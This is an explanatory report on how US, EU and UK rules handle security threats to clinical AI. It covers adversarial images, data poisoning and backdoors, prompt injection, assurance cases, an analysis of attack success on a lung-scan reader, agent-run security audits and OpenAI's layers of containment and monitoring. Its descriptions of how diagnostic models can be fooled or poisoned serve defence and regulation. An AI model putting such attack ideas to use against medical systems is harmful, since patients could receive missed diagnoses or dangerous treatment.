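The recommended tests include scans for known vulnerabilities, analysis of the program's code, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The maker should report who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, how and for how long they tested it, and what they found.

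None of the listed tests is specifically an attack on a model's predictions. The closest is fuzz testing, which feeds software large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it malfunctions. But an adversarial X-ray is a valid file that the software processes normally, and random changes, like the shuffled perturbations Bortsova and colleagues tested, rarely affect a model's predictions. A product could therefore pass a long fuzz test and still make wrong predictions on every attacked scan.

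The FDA asks for evidence that protections work against the threats in the maker's own threat model, including adversarial images if the maker lists them. A maker that leaves them out doesn't have to test against them unless an FDA reviewer notices the omission.

### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in January 2025, when it published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists some of the threats the draft names, including data poisoning, model theft, and model inversion, in which an attacker works out private details from a model's answers. The draft also names evasion, the usual security term for attacks with adversarial examples. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, thinks applicants should now address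 prompt injection as well.

The guidance was still a draft when Blue Goat Cyber reviewed it on 22 October 2026, 21 months after publication. The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority half of its list for the 2026 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the topics for fiscal 2027, but such a list is a plan that sets no deadline.

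FDA reviewers appear to be raising these threats anyway. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. The law firm links the increase to the draft and to the FDA's recognition of AAMI CR515:2025, a standards body's report on the security of machine-learning devices. Lawyers who advise applicants see these questions firsthand, but they also benefit if companies worry about them.

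Some of the draft's advice on data would make poisoning harder. Applicants should describe where their data came from, who labelled it and how they kept the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, which would make it harder for poisoned images to reach both sets but would not reveal a backdoor.

Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA was plainly thinking of accidents. It asks about controls against human error in collecting data, and about robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", a phrase that fits a new scanner more naturally than it fits an attacker. The agency also says it generally does not require a performance monitoring plan from makers who use the usual route, 510(k), which is based on equivalence to a product already on sale.

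### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Part of the difficulty is that when an AI model fails, people may be unable to explain why or be certain that a correction will always work. With ordinary software, a tester can usually run the program again with the same input and trace the error step by step. Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a report that the research organisation MITRE wrote under a US government contract after interviewing device makers, hospitals and consultants.

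Chase and colleagues also stress that many models give different answers to the same input. This is a serious problem for testing language models, but less so for a typical image classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the same scan once its parameters are fixed. Testers can repeat an attack on such a classifier exactly, so unpredictability is no reason to leave the attack out of testing.

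The report suggests guardrails, which are filters that check for suspicious inputs or behaviour, but warns that there may be no solid guarantees or convenient measures of how well they work. It recommends testing selected variations of the data to find "more obvious problems", and having experts attack the system by hand, since they can explore oddities that automated tests miss. It also recommends including the AI components in the threat model and restricting what they can access. The advice is sensible, but MITRE presents the report as a discussion paper and sets no minimum that a product has to meet.

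### Changing a model after authorisation

A maker that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will carry them out and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The National Law Review dates the final guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025.

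The arrangement lets patients benefit sooner from a better model. Its effect on security depends on whether the agreed tests include attacks, because a retrained model can become easier to fool without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is weak on retraining. It lists an algorithm change as an example of a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same. For such a change, a manufacturer may submit a shorter security file, mainly a statement about critical vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials (SBOM). This is reasonable for a change to a simple formula, but retraining can put a backdoor in a model's parameters without altering the architecture or connections. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer could still ask for more.

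Chase and colleagues distinguish locked models, which stay fixed between releases, from adaptive ones, which keep learning during use. A manufacturer can test each version of a locked model on the same data before release. An adaptive model may change without this testing, and an attacker can keep trying to feed it poisoned data. For a product that people have a motive to attack, a locked model with tested releases seems the safer choice, even if it improves more slowly.

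### Clinical software outside device review

These FDA rules apply only to medical devices, and much clinical AI is not legally a device. King & Spalding, another law firm, notes that the AI draft applies only to software that meets the statutory definition. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including some administrative tools and some decision aids for health professionals. A decision aid is excluded only if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exclusion, so the X-ray products remain subject to FDA review.

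Many AI scribes and some text-based advisers can therefore reach hospitals without the FDA checking their security, even though they are the products most exposed to prompt injection. The exclusion for decision aids also relies on doctors to catch bad advice, which the doctors in Barrit and colleagues' study often failed to do.

Hospitals also build models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called for a separate framework for models that academic hospitals develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks Congress should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Doctronic's renewal system, which operates under a state waiver, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

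On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments on it by November. The paper proposes to rank products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer would do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Both are good measures of what an attacker could achieve, but not of how easily someone could attack. A chatbot open to the whole internet might rank the same as a tool that only three specialists can use.

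### European law

In the EU, a maker needs a CE mark to sell medical software, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 sets the conditions. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national government designates, has to check the product first.

Annex I of the MDR requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security. They must protect a device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended, and must state the security measures that a hospital's own network needs. These passages do not mention machine learning, and "unauthorised access" does not cover some likely attackers, such as a dishonest dermatologist who is allowed to upload photographs or a patient who is allowed to type into a chatbot. The general duty to manage risks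 could still cover both if the maker anticipates them.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but the sentence on adversarial examples isn't limited to them, so it should cover the dermatologist.

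These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, including medical devices, which the MDR covers. The earlier date applies to uses listed in Annex III, which include pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency. An insurer's pricing model may therefore come under Article 15 eight months before a hospital's X-ray software does.

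A device counts as high-risk only if the MDR requires a notified body to check it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Products on sale before August 2028 are exempt from the new duties until their makers change the design significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I. Article 15's requirements would then apply to them only through further rules under the MDR.

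### The UK and international principles

The UK's device law is based on the directives that the MDR replaced, and the AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. The British regulator, the MHRA, works closely with the FDA. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 officials from both agencies discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

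In 2021, the two agencies and Health Canada had already agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to follow good security practices, and another is to test the doctor and the AI as a team. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published broader cybersecurity principles in 2020. The FDA says its own recommendations generally follow or expand on them. Principles like these help a company sell one product in several countries, but they are not binding.

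### One chest X-ray product in both systems

A hypothetical product shows how the rules fit together. It checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Its manufacturer built it on a public foundation model, trained it on X-rays from 12 hospitals, runs it on a cloud provider's servers and plans to retrain it every year.

In the United States, the company would probably use the 510(k) route. In the EU, the product would be in at least class IIa, the lower of the two middle risk classes, and probably in class IIb, because a missed collapsed lung can seriously harm a patient. Products in both classes need assessment by a notified body, so this one would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

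| Security evidence | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Recommended, with a hostile hospital network | Risk management required, with the threats left to the maker |
| List of software components | Required | Not named in the MDR or Article 15 |
| Plan for flaws found after sale | Required | Post-market surveillance required |
| Penetration test | Recommended, with a detailed report | Not named, but the notified body may ask for test results |
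| Protection against poisoned data | Named as a threat in draft guidance | Required "where appropriate" from August 2028 |
| Protection against adversarial images | Named as a threat in draft guidance | Required "where appropriate" from August 2028 |
| Security information for users | Recommended | Network requirements now, tested level of cybersecurity from August 2028 |

Both regulatory systems deal fairly well with an intruder who alters scans on their way to the cloud. The FDA's assumption that the network is hostile leads directly to encryption and checks on who sent the data, and the MDR's wording on unauthorised access supports the same measures.

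Regulators deal less well with the cloud. Chase and colleagues note that cloud providers are not regulated and that makers must follow a provider's rules when testing its systems. A ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, affected cancer treatment at over 170 facilities. Elekta could ask for security commitments in its contract, but it could not inspect everything its product depends on.

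EU rules would be clearer than US rules about the public foundation model. Article 15 of the AI Act refers to poisoned pre-trained components, so from August 2028 the company should be ready to explain where the model came from and what checks it ran on the model. In the United States, the issue would come up only if a reviewer raised it or the company identified it in its own threat model.

The company could probably satisfy either system's current rules without testing its model against adversarial noise. It would validate the software on patients from other hospitals, protect the network, commission a penetration test of the servers and promise updates. The 510(k) comparison might not expose the model's weakness to this noise, because an older product built on a similar neural network may well share it. But the FDA also considers new threats when it compares products, so a well-informed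 reviewer could still object.

### No attack, no budget and no pass mark

None of section 524B, the FDA's guidance, the MDR or Article 15 of the AI Act specifies a perturbation budget, a pass mark or an attack that a diagnostic model must withstand. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires makers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets them choose values suited to the product. The FDA similarly recommends that makers submit acceptance criteria for their own security controls.

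Article 9 is compatible with the FDA's view that nobody can calculate the probability of an incident, because the two concern different quantities. A tester can measure how often a particular attack succeeds on 1,000 scans, even though nobody knows how often a criminal will try it.

An accuracy threshold means little unless the rule also specifies the attack. Suppose a rule required models to keep 60% accuracy under attack. In Wang and colleagues' tissue tests, the foundation model UNI2-h would have passed against the one-step FGSM attack but failed badly against their universal pattern.

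Article 13 of the AI Act may lead makers to disclose some of these choices. From August 2028, a product's instructions must state the level of cybersecurity against which the maker tested it. Hospitals could compare products if makers report the attacks, budgets and results, but they will learn very little if makers say only that the product meets applicable standards.

It is currently hard to tell from public records whether a maker has done adversarial testing. The FDA publishes summaries of devices it has cleared, but federal rules require only a brief discussion of the tests that support equivalence, not the security file. Elnawawy and colleagues sometimes had to guess even the type of model from the device's task. If a summary doesn't mention adversarial testing, that is not evidence that the maker skipped it. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants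 and class III devices, the highest-risk group, so the hypothetical X-ray product would not need one.

Someone could count how many of the summaries for all the AI devices on the FDA's list mention an attack on the model. That would measure what makers disclose. Only the FDA could count how many makers tested for such attacks, because it holds the full applications.

### Should regulators fix the test?

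The case for mandatory tests is that a maker who chooses the attacks for testing its own product has a reason to choose weak ones. Weak testing occurs even in published research, where there is no product to sell. Hao and colleagues used a very weak test attack, and the X-ray noise detector's inventors never tried to evade it. With a common test, a hospital could at least compare two products on equal terms.

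The testing itself need not be expensive. If an attack fails on all of 59 randomly chosen scans, the maker can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 5% of similar scans:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This result covers only the attack the testers used. Computing a strong attack takes more work than running one, but it can still be quick, as Wang and colleagues' pattern showed.

One argument against writing a fixed set of test attacks into law is that attacks improve quickly. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated defences that had stopped nearly all the attacks in a fixed set. A regulator that had required testing against that set would have certified defences that hardly worked against adaptive attacks. Regulators also revise their rules slowly, as the long wait for the FDA's AI guidance shows.

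Makers would also optimise for whatever test the law named, and could end up with products like the Pittsburgh mammogram models, which did well on altered images but badly on genuine ones. No single limit on how much an attacker can change the input would suit every product either, since a limit on pixel changes can't be applied to a referral letter.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a regulatory framework that is too strict or too loose could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. A small company might well give up on a product if each country required testing against a different set of attacks. This is a good reason for countries to agree on tests, but a weaker reason to require none, because a hospital that discovers a weakness after installation also faces delays and costs.

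The objections are strongest against a fixed test that a maker could pass once and then advertise as proof of security. They are weaker against a minimum test used only to reject products, because a model that fails against an easy, well-known attack is clearly vulnerable to it, however old the attack is. Independent testers would still need to design new attacks for the product, since passing the minimum test shows only that the model can withstand the attack used in it.

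Regulators already have ways to do both. Section 524B allows but does not require the FDA to add binding requirements by regulation. The FDA could act sooner by recommending that penetration-test reports cover the model as well as the servers, and state what the testers knew, how large a change they allowed and how many attempts they made. In the EU, standards bodies can write the details of Article 15 into harmonised standards. A maker who follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, and the standards bodies can replace an outdated attack in the standard without waiting for lawmakers to amend the Act.

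## What it would take to justify a claim of security

A minimum test can only rule out weak products. To justify a claim that a product is safe, engineers in dangerous industries write an assurance case, a structured argument linking the claim to evidence. Suppose a carmaker claims that a car travelling at a certain speed can stop within 40 metres. Its evidence is 200 test stops, and its argument is that the test track resembles ordinary roads. If nobody tested the car on ice, the lack of ice tests is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

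Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, an assurance case about safety, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the FDA advocates them for medical devices. Security cases take the same form. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains that their writers split a broad claim into smaller ones until a test result, monitoring report or code review can support each.

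A long assurance case can still be a bad argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that even numerical confidence scores can create an illusion of rigour. It recommends that writers record why they raised each doubt and, most importantly, why they dismissed any of them, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

### A method for machine learning, tried on sepsis

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a six-stage method for writing a safety case about a machine-learning component. In the first two stages, engineers work out how the component could contribute to harm and turn those dangers into measurable requirements. The other four produce evidence about the data, the training, the finished model and its behaviour once installed. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian-detecting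 emergency brake for cars, reports a total of 34 pieces of evidence.

For cancer screening, a requirement might set acceptable rates of true and false positives. The right rates depend on how closely an independent clinician checks the model's output, and Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers who rely on that check to allow for automation bias. The people who verify the model must be sufficiently independent of its developers and must not share the test data with them.

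Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied part of the method to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They defined four hazards, each a clear overdose or underdose, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained the model with a penalty for every hazardous decision.

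Doctors had made a hazardous decision at 21,489 (2.2%) of 984,269 points in past patients' records. The original model would have made one at 20,079 of those points, and the retrained model at 18,929 (1.9%). Some of the doctors' decisions were probably deliberate, for reasons missing from the records. Festor and colleagues also omitted two AMLAS stages, data management and deployment.

The safety case did not account for an attacker, who could turn the new safety rules against the patient. Suppose someone changes a recorded blood pressure from 100 to 50. The rule against a maximum dose of vasopressors applies only when the recorded pressure is above 95, so it no longer protects this patient. The rule against leaving low pressure untreated now applies and pushes the model towards treatment that could do harm. The model would satisfy every requirement in its safety case while giving dangerous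 advice.

### What 3,000 correct answers can show

The usual evidence for a requirement is a test on randomly chosen cases. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* such cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, the probability of no errors is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A model with an error rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test without an error at most about 5% of the time, so 3,000 correct answers with no errors give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

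The same arithmetic helps an attacker. If the error rate is exactly 0.1%, someone who tries 3,000 random cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the model gets wrong. The attacker can then submit that case repeatedly, with an error rate of 100%. An attacker who can calculate gradients, or test on a copy of the model, does not need to search at random.

A larger test does not solve the problem, because attackers can make inputs that almost never occur by chance. If a backdoor trigger appears in one ordinary scan in ten million, misreading every scan with the trigger adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the model's error rate, and a test on three million scans has just a 26% chance of including one. The bound also does not cover scans altered by gradient attacks, because random sampling from a hospital's archive would never produce them.

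Past experience can mislead in a similar way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks. One step is the inference that no AI-enabled attack will cause more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, because no new kind of attack ever has. The paper presents this argument as incomplete, with unanswered doubts. The step needs a separate theory of why future attackers will resemble past ones. A hospital needs the same theory if it calls a product secure because nobody has reported an attack on it.

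### An assurance case for a lung-scan reader

A hypothetical product shows how much a security case can establish. The software marks possible cancers on chest CT scans, and a radiologist reads each scan with the marks on the screen. The top claim is that a person with upload access cannot cause a missed cancer without being detected.

Each term in this claim needs a definition. Upload access means an account that can send image files to the hospital's archive, such as a technician's or a partner clinic's. The account holder cannot change the model's parameters or the hospital's software, but may have downloaded the public foundation model that the maker built the product on. A missed cancer is one that the radiologist would have reported from the genuine scan. Detection means staff discover the tampering within 30 days, while treatment can still start early.

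| Claim | Evidence that could exist | Where the argument breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Input path: the model and the radiologist receive the scan exactly as the scanner made it | Tests in which altered, swapped and unsigned files fail a signature check | Outside clinics send unsigned scans, and someone at the scanner may get a false file signed |
| Training data: nobody with upload access has taught the model to miss cancers | Records of origin, reviews of samples, and a rule that keeps new uploads out of training until someone checks them | Testing cannot rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and the public model's own data may be untraceable |
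| Model: no change within a stated budget hides a cancer that the model would otherwise mark | Adaptive attacks by independent testers, and proofs for very small changes | A later attack may succeed, and the claim does not cover larger changes |
| Reader: the radiologist reports the cancer even if the model marks nothing | A trial with corrupted AI output and readers who do not expect it | Readers may follow the model, and an erased tumour leaves nothing to see |
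| Response: staff discover the tampering within 30 days | Drills with harmless alterations, and stored copies of what the model received | The miss looks like an honest mistake |

The claim about the reader has the least direct evidence. Barrit and colleagues tested doctors with a persuasive chatbot, and Mirsky and colleagues tested radiologists with forged scans. Neither study measured how often radiologists miss a visible tumour because corrupted imaging software has left it unmarked. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that existing assurance methods for AI diagnosis do not fully address how doctors interact with the AI.

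To support the claim about response, hospitals could use a monitoring service such as ACR Assess-AI. According to the review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), the service compares imaging models' predictions with radiologists' reports at several facilities and sends disagreements for review. It could catch a model's error caused by invisible noise, provided the radiologist still saw the cancer. If someone erased the tumour from the image, the model and the radiologist would probably both report a clear scan, and the service would find no disagreement.

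For the top claim to fail, an altered scan has to pass the input check, mislead the model and the radiologist, and escape notice for 30 days:

chance of success = *a* × *m* × *r* × *u*

Here *a* is the chance of passing the input check, *m* the chance that the model then misses the cancer, *r* the chance that the radiologist misses it too, and *u* the chance that nobody discovers the tampering in time. Each probability must be conditional on the attack having succeeded at the earlier steps. A radiologist's ordinary miss rate would be the wrong value for *r*, because the model has already marked the scan as clear.

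The figures below are invented, though the 90% is close to what Mirsky and colleagues found for erased tumours when they gave no warning.

| Attack | *a* | *m* | *r* | *u* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a scan made in the hospital | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| Tumour erased from a scan made in the hospital | 10% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 7% |
| Tumour erased from an outside clinic's scan | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 72% |

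An attacker who can choose will use an outside scan, so the hospital should judge its security by the 72%, not by an average of the rows. Making the model twice as resistant to noise would halve the 1% and leave the other two figures unchanged. Requiring partner clinics to sign their scans would do far more. So would repeating the scan before anyone rules out cancer, though this costs money and exposes the patient to another dose of radiation.

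The case fails as written, but part of it can support a narrower claim. The hospital could claim that someone who can upload files but not sign them cannot alter a scan made there without the software raising an alarm. Penetration testers could check this directly. The claim does not cover unsigned scans from other clinics or backdoors that a genuine scan might trigger, and the hospital would have to list both as open defeaters to present the case honestly.

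### Who should test, and how long the results last

A maker can mount the strongest attack on its own product because it has the model's parameters, but it also has the most to lose if the attack succeeds. Hospitals have good reason to want the truth but seldom employ anyone who can attack a neural network. Makers could test first, then give independent testers full access to the model. Another team should test the installed system at each hospital, because signature settings and staff habits vary.

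Hawkins and colleagues keep test data from developers to stop them from tuning a model to the test. Developers likewise should not know which attacks a security test will use, but the testers should know everything about the defence.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes a pilot that gives outsiders this kind of access. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A device maker could adopt similar terms without releasing its model's parameters to the public.

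In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. A successful attack is evidence of a flaw until someone fixes it, but a failed one shows only what those testers could do at the time. Retraining the model can make that result out of date, as can a new network connection, the release of a similar public model or the publication of a better attack. For every result, an assurance case should therefore give the date, the model version, what the testers knew, how many attempts they made and which events would require a new test.

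A safety case can also expire when neither the software nor the attackers have changed. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes this point about agents that manage a patient's care over a long period. As the patient's condition changes, it may no longer be appropriate for the agent to act alone, so the safety case should specify when the hospital must reassess whether to allow this.

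### AI agents as auditors

Repeated testing takes a lot of labor if people have to write and run every attack. Eniolade (2026) gave this work to three AI agents in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, published in July. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and instructions that included pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program it had to write. Each agent then ran four tests, combined the results into a score out of 100 and filed a report.

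The tests were an FGSM attack, a membership inference attack, a check of whether the model's stated probabilities matched real outcomes, and a measure of how much a case had to change before the model's answer changed. Three of the six models diagnosed breast cancer, and the other three predicted deaths in intensive care. Each agent audited every model three times, for 54 runs in total.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got full marks in all 18 runs, and the older GPT-4o did so in 11 of 18. Five of GPT-4o's seven failed runs ended without a report, one produced an empty file, and one had correct test results but wrong arithmetic. Claude's runs cost about $12 in total, or 67 cents each. At that price, a maker could repeat the audit after every update.

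Full marks meant that an agent's numbers were close to Eniolade's reference answers. The experiment therefore tested whether agents can carry out an audit plan, and the plan itself has a serious weakness. It calculates the score as

score = 35*f* + 25*m* + 20*c* + 20*b*

where *f*, *m*, *c* and *b* are the results of the four tests in the order above, each from 0 to 1. The value of *f* is 1 minus the fall in AUROC under attack. One breast cancer model had *f* = 0.521, so its AUROC fell by 0.479, from above 0.99 to only just better than chance. It still scored 71.2, which earns the verdict "conditional". Even a model with *f* = 0 can reach 65, the lowest score for that verdict, if it does perfectly on the other tests.

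At the other extreme, two models trained to resist FGSM had a perfect *f* of 1.0. Eniolade acknowledges that the training may have worked, or that the attack may have been too weak because it took its gradients from a simpler substitute model. The audit does not show which explanation is correct, so its perfect result would not support the claim about the model in the lung-scan case.

All six models were also small statistical models that work on tables of numbers, and the audit did not look for poisoning. In a harder trial, researchers would give agents image networks, plant backdoors in some of them, withhold the pseudocode, and count both the flaws found and the false alarms. The strongest agents of late 2026 are much more capable than the three tested, so they might do well in such a trial. Attackers can use the same agents, which is another reason to be wary of old test results.

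### Other high-stakes AI

Some of the problems in the lung-scan case would arise wherever an AI system controls something valuable. A loan applicant can profit from misleading a bank's model, much as a dermatologist can from misleading an insurer's. Companies in many industries build on the same few public models, so a single attack may succeed against several products. Banks and courts also rely on people to check AI advice, and there is little reason to expect them to resist a persuasive wrong answer better than doctors did.

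Medicine has an unusual safeguard because the patient is usually still available for another scan, a blood test or a biopsy. A bank has no comparable way to check a forged salary record. But the truth about a diagnosis may take years to emerge, and patients vary so much that a corrupted answer can pass for an unusual case. Medical images also tend to be more standardised than images in fields such as driving, which helps attackers.

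OpenAI is working towards safety cases for training its most capable models, but has so far published only initial guidelines. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It describes four layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxes that limit what the model can reach, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring.

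These layers resemble the five claims about the lung-scan reader, since each is meant to hold if another fails. The threat differs because OpenAI must guard against the model as well as outsiders, whereas an imaging model has no plans of its own. Recovery also differs. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A hospital can switch off an imaging model quickly too, but the wrong reports stay in patients' records until staff trace everyone whose scan the model read.

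### Protect the system or strengthen the model?

The best argument for relying mainly on the system around the model for security is that engineers can inspect a signature check or a fixed list of drugs and show that it works whatever the model does. Hawkins and colleagues similarly allow engineers to demand less of a model where parts that do not use machine learning back it up. By contrast, *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), which proposes a standard for AI in health care, accepts that the field is least equipped to argue that a system will behave as its role requires even when nothing constrains it.

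The opposing view is that the model itself must be robust, because no system can block every hostile input and remain useful. A patient has to be able to describe symptoms, and the model has to act on the description. Doctronic's fixed list of drugs offers no protection if a patient's messages lead the model to stop treating a side effect as a problem.

OpenAI relies on both approaches at different stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, the company depends mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once staff and the public use the model, because the model has then left the sandbox.

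The choice between a more robust model and other safeguards depends on whether anything other than the model can recognise a harmful input or action. A digital signature can reveal that a CT scan has been altered, so the lung-scan hospital should pay for signatures before it pays for a more robust model. No equivalent check exists for a false symptom reported in a chat, and the model's own judgement matters much more there. Nobody can yet support a strong claim about how reliable that judgement is under attack, so a clinic that uses a chat agent should limit what the agent can do on a patient's word alone.
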